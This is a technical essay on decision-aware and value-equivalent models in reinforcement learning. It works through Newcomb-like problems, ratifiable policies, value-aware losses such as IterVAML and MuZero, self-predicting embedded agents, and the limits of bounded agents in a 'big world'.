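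These payoffs come from Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who also give the predictor an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability

q = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

An agent that always one-boxes finds the box full with probability α and earns 10α on average. An agent that always two-boxes finds it full with probability 1 − α and earns 11 − 10α on average. These averages are equal at α = 0.55, and one-boxing is the better policy above that. The table uses α = 0.9.

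| Chance that the agent one-boxes | Chance that the box is full | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In every row, two-boxing yields 1 more than one-boxing, because the contents of the box depend on the policy and not on the action. An agent that learns the value of each action from experience therefore has a reason to two-box more often, whatever its current policy. If it lowers its probability of one-boxing by 0.1, it expects a gain of 0.1 based on its data, but it loses 0.7.

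All of this depends on the predictor reading the policy. Bell and colleagues point out that if the predictor instead foresaw the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. The reward would be 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing under every policy, and a standard learner would find the better action.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, holding fixed the environment's response to the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable because, when the predictor has predicted one-boxing, two-boxing would pay 10 instead of 9.

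Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They assume the learner's choices become greedy over time, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. They prove that such a learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy. If it settled on any other, a different action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would change its policy. A learner that settles in Newcomb's problem therefore earns 2 when it could have earned 9.

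The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, an agent takes action 1 with probability p. Action 1 pays 1 − 100(p − 0.5)² and action 2 pays 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50. But action 1 pays more at every p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take it, which earns −24.

There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that uses the same policy, and each earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, so a learner may settle on *b* and earn half of what it could.

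If the environment's response changes continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action game whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, and prove that a common type of learner almost surely never settles on it. They also tested a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss scores −10, a win scores 1, and the opponent plays with the same probabilities as the agent. Learners that usually took the action with the best record kept switching between the three moves, and each cycle lasted longer than the one before. They conjecture that these learners never settle.

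A learner that never settles can even do better than one that does. Suppose an agent faces the 90% predictor, estimates each action's value by its average past reward, and takes the other action in 1% of rounds to explore. While the agent favors one-boxing, one-boxing earns 8.92 on average and two-boxing earns 9.92. Its estimate for two-boxing eventually rises above its estimate for one-boxing, so it switches. Two-boxing then earns only 2.08, the estimate soon falls below 8.92, and the agent switches back. It two-boxes about seven times to explore for every time it does so deliberately, so it one-boxes in almost 99% of rounds and earns close to 9. The agent does this well only by luck, because it has a high estimate for one-boxing to return to. An agent whose estimate for one-boxing has fallen below 2 keeps two-boxing.

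Bell and colleagues leave agents that learn a model as an open problem, but much of their argument seems to carry over. Suppose an agent repeatedly fits a fixed model to data from its current policy and plans in that model. If its policy settles and it keeps exploring, the model's rewards and transitions will match the environment's response to that policy. The policy must also be the best one in the model, since planning no longer changes it, and this makes it ratifiable. MuZero has this structure because it repeatedly plans, collects data and refits its model. In Newcomb's problem, each round of planning would find an apparent improvement, but these changes would lead from 9 down to 2.

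### A fixed model with the right values

The failure above concerns learning, so we can still ask whether a value-equivalent model of Newcomb's problem exists. The answer is an original calculation and does not come from any of these papers. An agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 10q from the opaque box and another 1 whenever it two-boxes. Substituting the formula for q gives

10q + (1 − p) = p × 10α + (1 − p) × (11 − 10α)

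The right-hand side is the value of the same policy in a fixed model where one-boxing always gives a reward of 10α and two-boxing always gives 11 − 10α. This model gives the correct value for every policy, including randomized ones. At α = 0.9 the rewards are 9 and 2, so an agent that plans in this model will one-box.

The model achieves this even though it is wrong about the average reward of each action. For an agent that one-boxes half of the time, it assigns 9 to one-boxing and 2 to two-boxing, when the true averages are 5 and 6. The errors cancel, so the policy's value is 5.5 in both the model and the environment. Here a decision-aware model seems better than an accurate one, since the model that matches this agent's data would lead it to two-box.

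However, ordinary data are evidence against the equivalent model. If the agent records its actions and rewards under the 50% policy, a model with rewards 5 and 6 fits the records better than the equivalent model does, with an average squared error 16 lower per round. A value-aware loss doesn't help if it also compares predictions with outcomes for each action, as MuZero's reward loss does.

The agent could find the equivalent model by recording only its average reward under each policy. Suppose it one-boxes 75% of the time for many rounds, then 25% of the time for many rounds, and the averages are 7.25 and 3.75. The only fixed rewards that fit both averages are 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. To find them this way, the agent has to know in advance that the information about which action earned which reward is misleading, and discard it. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners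 that assign values to whole policies in this way and usually end up with the best of the policies they consider.

An agent can also try each pure policy without exploring. It gets 9 while it only one-boxes and 2 while it only two-boxes. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't keep exploring only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it continues to take are equally good. Every deterministic policy satisfies this, so such a learner can settle on one-boxing. Continued exploration would rule out one-boxing here, although it ordinarily protects a learner from settling on a bad policy.

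The equivalent model exists only because this predictor's response is linear in p. If the predictor instead filled the box whenever the agent one-boxes with probability above one half, a policy with p just above 0.5 would earn almost 10.5. No policy would earn exactly 10.5, so there would be no best policy. Bell and colleagues mostly assume a continuous response, partly to exclude such cases. For this predictor, a fixed model that is right about both pure policies assigns a reward of 10 to one-boxing and 1 to two-boxing. It gives the policy with p = 0.55 a value of 5.95, but that policy earns 10.45.

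### A game with no equivalent model

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and a predictor samples its prediction from the agent's policy. The agent earns 1 if its action differs from the prediction and 0 otherwise. This closely resembles Death in Damascus, one of the problems that Bell and colleagues study, in which a traveler tries to avoid the city where Death expects to find him. The following derivation about models is again original.

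If the agent takes the first action with probability p, the prediction is the first action with probability p too. The first action then pays 1 − p and the second pays p, so the policy earns

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

Both pure policies earn 0, and choosing at random with equal probability earns 0.5, which is the most possible.

Any fixed one-step model assigns reward r₁ to the first action and r₂ to the second, so it values the policy at p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂. This is linear in p, while the true value is a parabola. A line meets a parabola in at most two points, so a fixed model gives the correct value for at most two policies. If it is correct for both pure policies, then r₁ = r₂ = 0 and it values every policy at 0, although the true value at p = 0.5 is 0.5.

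According to an earlier result, a model only has to be right about the deterministic policies, because one of them is always optimal. Here the model with zero rewards is right about both deterministic policies, but neither is optimal. Grimm and colleagues showed that a model which is right about every deterministic policy is also right about all mixtures of them. That result fails here too, because the model with zero rewards is wrong about every mixture.

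The fixed model still fails when some error is allowed. The line with the smallest maximum error is flat at 0.25, and it is off by 0.25 at p = 0, 0.5 and 1. With one-step rewards, the planner's loss is at most twice this error, or 0.5. The line gives every policy the same value, and a planner that breaks the tie in favor of a pure policy loses 0.5, the entire achievable reward.

Learning from experience works only if the agent's policy can settle on a mixture of actions. The policy p = 0.5 is ratifiable, since both actions then have an expected reward of 0.5. But a learner that takes its favorite action 99% of the time never plays this policy, and averages a reward of 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 per round whichever action it favors. Bell and colleagues tested learners that choose randomly but favor the action with the higher estimated value, in a variant of Death in Damascus whose best policy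 is to flee two thirds of the time. These learners reliably reached that policy if their choices became less random slowly enough.

A fixed model can also fail to give the correct values of deterministic policies. Suppose a delivery robot visits a northern and a southern neighborhood on alternate days, and at each door it either rings or leaves the parcel outside. Residents of the two neighborhoods talk to each other and cooperate only with a robot that does the same in both. A consistent robot earns 1 per day and an inconsistent one earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a consistent policy is worth 10 from either neighborhood and an inconsistent one is worth 0. If a fixed model gives the correct value for always ringing, it must satisfy r + 0.9 × 10 = 10, where r is the reward for ringing in the north, so r = 1. If it gives the correct value for ringing only in the north, it must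 satisfy r + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so r = 0. No fixed model can do both, whatever its transition probabilities.

Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, which favors fixed models. Most of a car's surroundings, for example, respond to what the car does and not to its policy. If the response to the policy is weak, the earlier error bound applies. Suppose a model has the right transitions and its rewards are off by at most 0.01 under any policy. With γ = 0.99, planning in it loses at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2 in discounted return, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a fixed model is adequate. A fixed model can do badly when the response is strong, as when many copies of the same agent are deployed and everyone knows how they behave.

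### Giving the model the policy as an input

One fix is to let the model's rewards and transitions depend on the policy. For the game against the predictor, such a model would take p as an input and return 2p(1 − p). The agent would then choose among policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues mention recent methods that learn to predict a policy's value from a description of it, and say these could in principle avoid the failures they found, though it remains to be seen how practical the methods are.

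Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent that chooses among policies. It considers a finite list of probabilities of one-boxing, calculates what each would earn, and picks the best. In simulations of Newcomb's problem, it chose the optimal policy at every predictor accuracy they tried. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that an agent can plan well in a policy-dependent environment once it has the right model of how the environment responds, but not how it would get that model.

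One obstacle is that there can be too many policies to test. An agent that chooses between two actions in each of 10 states, with 11 possible probabilities in each state, has 11¹⁰ policies, or about 26 billion. With a fixed model, the agent doesn't have to test them all, because data about each action determine the value of every policy. This doesn't work when the model depends on the policy, since in general the world's response to some policies implies nothing about its response to others.

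The designer can restore the shortcut by assuming a form for the response. If the value is known to be a quadratic function of p, its values at three policies determine it. In the game against the predictor, the values at p = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 0.5 and 0, which gives 2p(1 − p). But the assumption can be wrong. With the predictor that fills the box only when p exceeds one half, the values at the same three policies are 1, 0.5 and 10. The quadratic through these points gives 1.6 at p = 0.6, while the true value is 10.4. To use this method, an agent needs a class of response functions that contains the real one, or at least one that gives the right values. This is the weaker form of realizability that value equivalence already required, applied to how other agents react.

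The agent also has to represent its own policy as an input to its model, and a policy stored in a neural network with millions of weights could be about as large as the agent itself. The idea behind decision-aware models may help, because other people don't respond to every detail of a policy. Bell and colleagues note that people generally use simplified models of how a self-driving car behaves. If other drivers care only about how often the car yields, the model needs that one number instead of the whole policy. This seems the most promising way to extend decision-aware models to policy-dependent environments, but someone has to know which features of the policy others notice. If the designer leaves one out, the agent has the same problem as the one that had no state for the light.

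### Predicting one's own actions as part of the world

Another fix drops the separation between agent and environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines a universe as a joint probability distribution over the agent's actions and perceptions. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe, so it describes the agent's own behavior along with the rest of the world. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule on its own actions as well as its observations. To evaluate an action, it works out what it would expect to perceive if it learned that it had taken that action.

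To apply this to Newcomb's problem with the 90% predictor, suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In one it always one-boxes and the box is full with probability 0.9, and in the other it always two-boxes and the box is full with probability 0.1. Taking one box would rule out the universe where it always two-boxes, so the agent expects 9 from one-boxing, and by the same reasoning 2 from two-boxing. These are the rewards in the value-equivalent model. An agent that didn't treat its own action as evidence would expect the box to be full with probability 0.5 either way, so it would two-box, expecting 6 instead of 5.

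But after one round of one-boxing, the universe of two-boxers has probability zero, and the agent has no prediction for what would happen if it took both boxes. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent's mixture of hypotheses to give every possible history a positive probability. We can meet this requirement by adding a universe in which the agent acts at random and the box is full half of the time. If all three universes are equally likely at the start, the agent expects 7.67 from one-boxing and 3.33 from two-boxing. After many rounds of one-boxing with mostly full boxes, it keeps one-boxing because it expects about 9 from that and about 6 from two-boxing. Two-boxing is now worth about 6 because taking both boxes would be evidence that the agent acts at random.

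This success is fragile because an action is evidence about the agent's policy only while the agent is uncertain about that policy. Suppose that the one-boxing universe allows for rare slips, so the agent one-boxes 99% of the time in it and finds the box full with probability 0.892. The two-boxing universe is its mirror image. The agent again starts by one-boxing. After four rounds with full boxes, it is so confident of being a one-boxer that it would interpret taking both boxes as a slip the predictor hadn't expected. It now expects 8.97 from two-boxing and 8.91 from one-boxing, so it takes both boxes in the fifth round.

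The same thing happens to an agent that explores forever and learns to predict itself correctly. It will accurately predict that two-boxing always earns 1 more than one-boxing. The agent therefore keeps one-boxing only if it doesn't learn what two-boxing would pay under its current policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. An agent may believe that any deviation would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never deviate to find out. Such a belief helps in Newcomb's problem, but elsewhere it can lock the agent into a bad policy.

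The approach works well when an agent meets an exact copy of itself once. In the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues use, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. This problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If both copies cooperate with probability p and draw their actions independently, each gets 1 + p on average, although a player would get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating if the other's p were held fixed.

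The approach doesn't solve the game of differing from a prediction, however. The agent uses its beliefs to predict the result of each action and then picks the best one, and a deterministic choice is always among the best. A predictor that reads a deterministic policy matches it every time, so the agent earns 0. To solve the game, the agent would have to be indifferent between the actions and also happen to break ties at random with equal probability. Meulemans and colleagues set aside theories that choose whole policies, partly because these are hard to formalize in their setting.

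This repair also requires the agent to represent more than it would if its model only took a policy as an input, because each hypothesis has to include the process that produces the agent's behavior. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) argue that some self-representation is unavoidable. They claim that when environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations, an agent can do well on average across many of them only if it reflects on itself.

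The embedded approach's guarantee again depends on a form of realizability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its mixture gives enough probability to the true universe, which contains the agent. They note that this universe is harder to specify than an ordinary environment because the agent's behavior depends on its prior and planning method. If a designer changes the prior to include the true universe, the agent's behavior changes, and so does the true universe. They also describe work by Wyeth and Hutter on an agent that predicts its own actions and observations with a standard universal prior over computable hypotheses, but whose own behavior lies outside that class.

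Meulemans and colleagues show that suitable classes exist, using either the reflective oracles that solved the problem for ordinary Bayesian agents or a new universal predictor that can predict programs that consult it. Both are idealized, and self-modeling at that level requires more computation than any embedded agent could perform.

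## Deciding what matters with limited computation

A decision-aware model should save an embedded agent effort because the agent has to learn only what affects its choices, but finding out what affects them also takes computation. Under value equivalence, a feature of the world matters if it changes the values of the policies in a stated set. The agent doesn't know those values, so it has to judge relevance by its own estimates, which may be wrong.

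### Training a model on current estimates

The first value-aware loss avoided relying on a value estimate by measuring the model's error on the worst function in a class, so how strict it is depends on the class. If the class contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, because a constant has the same expected value under any prediction. If it contains every function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the loss equals the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far, on average, the model's probability would have to move to match the true distribution. In that case, only the true model has zero loss.

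Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), replaced the worst function with the agent's current estimate. His method, IterVAML, builds on value iteration, which starts from the immediate rewards and repeatedly computes a new estimate of the values from the last one. Each round uses the model only to find the expected value of the next state under the current estimate, so the model has to be right only about that. A round has five steps:

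1. The agent acts for a while and records each state, action, reward and next state.
2. It looks up the current estimated value of every recorded next state. These values are the targets.
3. It picks the model whose expected next values come closest to the targets, by total squared error over all records so far.
4. It fits a reward function to the recorded rewards.
5. It computes a new estimate from the fitted rewards and the new model, and adopts the policy that looks best under that estimate.

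Based on immediate rewards, a full battery is worth 1 to the delivery robot and a low battery is worth 0.3. In the first round, the target for a delivery on a full battery is therefore 1 if the battery stays full and 0.3 if it becomes low. Any model that predicts an average of 0.65 is perfect for that round.

Farahmand proves that, with enough data, the model chosen in a round is about as good for the current estimate as the best model in the class. The class doesn't have to contain the true model. It doesn't even have to contain one model that is right for every estimate, because the agent can switch models between rounds. An example is the class of three-state models that had to give states 1 and 3 equal probability, when the true probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The model (0.5, 0, 0.5) is right for the function that picks out state 1, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for the one that picks out state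 2, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the one that picks out state 3. No model in the class is right for all three, so none is value equivalent for this set of functions, but IterVAML could still use the class.

The price is a loose bound. After K rounds, the average loss from using the final policy is at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² × [ C × (e_fit + γ × e_model) + 2γ^K × R_max ]

Here e_model is the model's error on the worst value function the planner might use, e_fit is the error in computing a new estimate, and R_max is the largest reward. C measures how well the data cover the states that other policies would visit. It is 1 at best and infinite if some policy reaches states not in the data. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 19,800. Even with C = 1, no fitting error and unlimited rounds, a model error of 0.001 allows a loss of 19.6 when no policy has a value above 100.

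Farahmand left experiments to later work, and the early ones went badly. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) identified two reasons in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. First, a model can predict a state unlike any in the data, where the value estimate is meaningless, and still have zero loss if the estimate there happens to match the target. Second, when the estimate changes, the match disappears, and the model may get stuck or move even further from the data. On a simulated pendulum, IterVAML's loss gave the lowest error in predicted value with linear models but diverged rapidly with neural networks.

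Their remedy is to go back to predicting the next state, but weight the squared error in each dimension by the square of the value estimate's slope in that dimension. An error of 0.1 where the slope is 30 then adds 9 to the loss, while an error of 2 where the slope is 0 adds nothing. On harder control problems, this method matched a leading model-based algorithm, and it performed better with small models and with irrelevant dimensions.

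A model that is accurate one step ahead may also fail when the agent runs it for several steps. *λ-models* (2023) reports that predicting values accurately one step ahead was not enough for methods that simulate several steps. Its solution is to train the model on the sum of the losses for each number of steps, which forces the model to compromise between them.

### A loss that penalizes the correct model

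*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) puts the losses of IterVAML and MuZero into one family with two parameters, m and b. The computation is the same throughout the family.

- The input is a recorded stretch of m + b steps that starts in some state.
- For the prediction, the model simulates m steps from that state, and the value function estimates the value of the simulated state it reaches.
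- The target consists of the b real rewards after step m, discounted, plus the discounted estimate for the real state at step m + b. An older copy of the value function usually supplies that estimate.
- The update reduces the squared difference between prediction and target.

| Method | m | b | What the loss can train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterVAML | 1 or more | 0 | The model |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | The model and the value function |
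| Learning values without a model | 0 | 1 or more | The value function |

IterVAML's original loss compares the target with the model's expected value. Calculating this expectation often takes too much computation, so an agent usually samples from the model instead, which introduces an error.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance. A correct stochastic model also predicts 0 or 10 with equal chance, but its draw is independent of what really happened. Its squared error is 0 half of the time and 100 the other half, so the average is 50. A deterministic model that always predicts a state worth 5 has a squared error of 25 every time. Both models have the right expected value. Both averages include 25 from the randomness of the world, which no model can avoid. The correct model's other 25 comes from the randomness of its own draws.

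This penalty can make a wrong model look better than the correct one. The table includes a model that always predicts a state worth 8.

| Model | Loss with one sample | Loss with the average of four samples | Loss after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 with equal chance (correct) | 50 | 31.25 | 25 |
| Always 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always 8 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

With one sample, the model that overestimates the next state by 3 has a lower loss than the correct model. Averaging k samples divides the penalty by k, so four samples are enough to give the correct model the lower loss here, but they wouldn't be if the wrong model predicted 7. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if the model that minimizes it also minimizes the error we care about, and they prove that the sampled losses are not calibrated for stochastic models.

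The loss is easy to correct because the agent can draw as many samples from its own model as it likes. It draws at least two, estimates the variance of their values, divides by k, and subtracts the result from the loss. In the example, this removes exactly the model's own contribution. Subtracting the full variance instead would reward a model for being noisy. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the corrected version of IterVAML's loss is calibrated.

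The correction doesn't repair MuZero's way of learning values. MuZero's loss also moves the estimated value of the simulated state toward a target computed from the real state, which may be a different one. Suppose the model is perfect, and the next state is equally likely to be A, worth 0, or B, worth 10. Whichever state the model draws, the real state is still equally likely to be A or B, so the targets for A and B both average 5. The agent therefore learns that both states are worth 5, and if it can later choose between them, it has no reason to prefer B.

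With the correction, the loss depends only on the average of the two estimates. It is equally low for the true values of 0 and 10, for 5 and 5, and for the reversed values of 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only to train the model and learning the values of real states separately, with m = 0.

A deterministic model avoids the penalty altogether, and most agents like MuZero use one. But it needs a state worth exactly 5 to predict. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists if the state space is bounded, closed and connected, and the transitions, the encoding and the value function are continuous. Under these conditions, the value has to pass through 5 on the way from a state worth 0 to one worth 10. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the model. It also covers only one step and one value function, so when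 the value estimate changes, the state that was worth 5 may be worth 7, and the model has to change too.

They tested the correction on small random problems and on simulated bodies. Each small problem had 50 states with 10 possible successors each, a fixed policy and known rewards. They limited the models' rank, as Grimm and colleagues had done, and averaged over 1,000 problems per setting. When transitions were almost deterministic, the correction made no difference. With more randomness, the corrected IterVAML loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted values. MuZero's loss did poorly even in deterministic problems, because the models started out noisy and the error depends on the model's randomness. The correction didn't fully fix this, since training still got stuck on plateaus when the world had little randomness.

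The experiments simulated a humanoid in three tasks and a dog in four, with at least 20 random seeds per task. The effect of correcting the loss varied a lot between problems. Correcting MuZero's loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid, but the correction made less difference to IterVAML's loss and on the dog tasks. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic, while the best humanoid agents used a deterministic model and IterVAML's loss. The general lesson for small agents is firmer because it rests on proofs. Training on a value-aware loss can miss a model with the right values even when the model class contains one, just as maximum likelihood can.

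### Errors about relevance that preserve themselves

A value-aware loss measures the model's errors by their effect on the current value estimate. If the estimate wrongly ignores a feature, the model gets no training signal about that feature, and this can keep the estimate wrong.

Suppose the robot passes a rack of key cards on its way to a locked door. Taking a card gives a reward of −0.1. At the door, the robot can go the long way round for a reward of 1, or try the lock for a reward of 10 if it has a card and 0 if it doesn't. The robot once tried the lock without a card and has gone the long way ever since, so it estimates that arriving at the door is worth 1, with or without a card. It occasionally acts at random and takes a card, so its records include cases where taking a card left it holding one.

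Value-aware training doesn't use these records. A model in which the card vanishes predicts a next state worth 1, which matches the target exactly. In that model, taking a card carries a penalty of 0.1 and achieves nothing, so the robot never does it on purpose. It will discover what the card does only if it happens to take one and try the lock on the same trip. If each has a 2.5% chance per trip, the discovery takes 1,600 trips on average. If it required four such accidents on the same trip, it would take about 2.6 million.

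Unlike the robot that believes its charger is broken, which never collects the data that would correct it, this robot has the data about taking cards, but the loss gives them no weight. A robot trained to predict observations wouldn't know what the card does either, but it would know that it could arrive at the door holding one. If it seeks out combinations it hasn't tried, it could test the card at the door on its next trip.

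The error doesn't have to last. Once the robot opens the lock with a card, its value estimate for arriving with one rises to 10. In the next round, the model in which the card vanishes has a squared error of 81 on every recorded occasion when the robot took a card. Since IterVAML retrains on all past records, it fixes the model without new data. Relevance spreads backward from rewards, one step per round. This only works if the robot happens to find the reward, its value function can depend on the card, and its records still mention the card. A small agent that saves memory by recording only what seems relevant at the time won't have recorded the card.

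The method that weights errors by slope has a similar problem, since it ignores any dimension where the slope is zero. Voelcker and colleagues (2022) note this but add that in practice the slope is rarely zero at more than a few points. A slope near zero causes a milder problem. A slope of 0.01 multiplies the squared error by 0.0001, so the model learns about that dimension very slowly.

Designers usually add an auxiliary loss that trains the model to predict the agent's own encoding of the next state, so that the model learns about transitions before the value estimates are any good. In the 2025 experiments on simulated bodies, agents trained without the auxiliary loss failed completely on the humanoid, and so did agents trained with only the auxiliary loss. The value-aware loss therefore helped, but it wasn't enough by itself.

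The auxiliary loss undoes part of the saving in computation, because the model now has to predict everything in the encoding. It can also lead the model to predict the wrong values. A deterministic model minimizes this loss by predicting the average next encoding, which has the average value only if value is a linear function of the encoding (plus a constant). Suppose a battery is equally likely to end up empty, worth 0, or full, worth 10. The average is a half-full battery, which could be worth 9, since half a charge may be enough for most trips. The model would then predict 9 when the right answer is 5. *λ-models* describes the same trade-off, in which the combined loss makes training stable but no longer ensures that the best model has the lowest loss.

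### The cost of planning

Suppose the agent has a model with the right values. The optimality theorem for proper value equivalence covers any policy that is optimal in the model, but finding such a policy can be harder than learning the model. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a few pages. An agent that knows them, and knows that its opponent picks legal moves at random, has an exact model of its environment, but no computer can work out the best move in every position.

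*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) raises this kind of objection to exact value equivalence, which assumes the agent can plan with complete fidelity to the true environment. It instead proposes Arumugam and Van Roy's lossy compression, which limits how much the agent learns. But the chess player has nothing left to learn, so their bound on its regret is zero. The bound assumes the agent follows the best policy for its model, so it leaves out the computation needed to find that policy.

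Farahmand's bound also includes an error for inexact updates and a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1, that last term falls below 1 only after 1,054 rounds. The bound shows how much accuracy the agent loses by stopping early, but it doesn't account for what happens in the world while the rounds are running.

What the agent ought to do can depend on the reward it loses while computing, which the model omits. Suppose a robot considers 10 actions at each step, takes a millisecond to evaluate each sequence of actions, and loses 0.01 of reward for each second that it stands still. Looking four steps ahead takes 10 seconds and loses 0.1 of reward. Looking five steps ahead takes 100 seconds and loses 1. If the fifth step would improve the plan by 0.5, the robot should stop at four, even though the five-step plan scores higher in the model. The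 robot can't know that the improvement is 0.5 until it has done the search, so it needs to estimate the result of a search it hasn't finished.

Standard probability theory doesn't provide such estimates, because in it a Bayesian agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and the result of the search follows from its model. Uncertainty about such consequences is called logical uncertainty. In their essay for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant explain why ordinary methods don't extend to it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. An agent that starts from a computable prior over mathematical claims and updates on whatever it proves therefore has no fully correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing back and forth forever. This is the non-realizability problem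 again, now about the contents of the agent's own model. Unlike the two-hypothesis robot, whose hypotheses didn't include the world, this agent would have trouble even if it held the true model of the world.

Logical induction is one response, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as an early attempt. A classical rational agent's beliefs must protect it against every set of bets that would guarantee a loss. Logical induction requires protection only against bets that can be found by quick computation. It is a theory of reasonable belief about unfinished calculations, and it doesn't determine how long a robot should search.

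MuZero's practical answer is a value network that in effect estimates how the unfinished part of the search would turn out. These estimates are often excellent, but they come with no guarantee and require a large amount of computation beforehand. Value equivalence can similarly shift computation from planning to fitting the model. The loop of four delivery stops had an equivalent model in which the robot never moves and earns a tenth of the current stop's value at each step. Planning in this model is trivial, but writing down its rewards requires already knowing the values. An agent that uses such a model still has to calculate the values when it fits the model, and this saves computation only if the agent uses the result many times.

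### Learning and running time as part of the world

The fixed set of states in a Markov decision process normally describes what is outside the agent. An embedded agent's learning, memory and running time are also part of the world, and they affect its reward.

Suppose a robot can take a familiar route that earns 0.6 per trip or a new one that earns either 0.9 on every trip or 0.1 on every trip, with equal probability. The robot's model has one state and assigns the new route its average reward, 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the familiar route is worth 6 and always taking the new one is worth 5, so the planner picks the familiar route. But the robot could try the new route once and then keep the better of the two. Half of the time it would get 0.9 on every trip, which is worth 9. Otherwise it would get 0.1 once and return to the familiar route, which is worth 0.1 + 0.9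 × 6 = 5.5. The average is 7.25, compared with 6 for the best policy in the model. The model gives the correct expected value for every fixed policy, but the robot still loses 1.25 because the model's state doesn't include what the robot has learned about the new route.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent needs a way of updating its beliefs that accounts for its limited resources, and that nobody has a full theory of how to do this. Bayesian updating assumes that the agent is large enough to represent every possibility from the start and learns by ruling some out. It is also the main known way to keep an agent's plans consistent over time, so an agent that updates differently may later act against its own plans. A small agent that plans far ahead therefore has to predict what it will do after it has learned more, and decide how far to rely on that prediction.

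Reinforcement learning researchers have recently taken up the same concern under the name "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is bigger than any agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to represent the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design problem in terms of information. A small agent can't store everything about the world, so it has to select the right information to take in, keep and discard.

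A delivery example shows why continual adjustment can beat a fixed model. Suppose the probability that customers in a district are at home alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, starting at 0.9 and switching every 100 days. Each day the robot can deliver there and earn 1 if the customer is home, or work at the depot for a guaranteed 0.5. Either way, it learns whether the customer was home. The robot's model can store only one number, the probability that a customer is home. If the robot fits this number to all of its records, the number approaches 0.5 and the robot earns 0.5 a day on average. If it uses only the last ten days, it picks the better job except for about five days after each change, and earns about 0.68. A robot that could also store the schedule of changes could earn 0.70.

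No fixed model in this class is much use, but a sequence of them is nearly as good as the larger model. Farahmand's original IterVAML would not find such a sequence, because it retrains on all records, and his proof assumes that the transition probabilities never change. The small robot does well with a rule for changing its model, but the theorems about value equivalence don't cover such rules because they concern one model at a time.

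*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of an agent inside its world. The environment is a computation that can simulate any algorithm and in which every small part changes by the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next color depends on its current color and its eight neighbors. The agent is a program that occupies a finite region of this environment, and its memory, learning rule and policy are all patterns in that region. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to one that interacts with a partially observed environment with infinitely many states. The finite region limits the agent's capacity, so there are always sequences of behavior that it can't produce. This holds for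 an agent of any size, so researchers don't have to impose a limit on memory or computation by hand.

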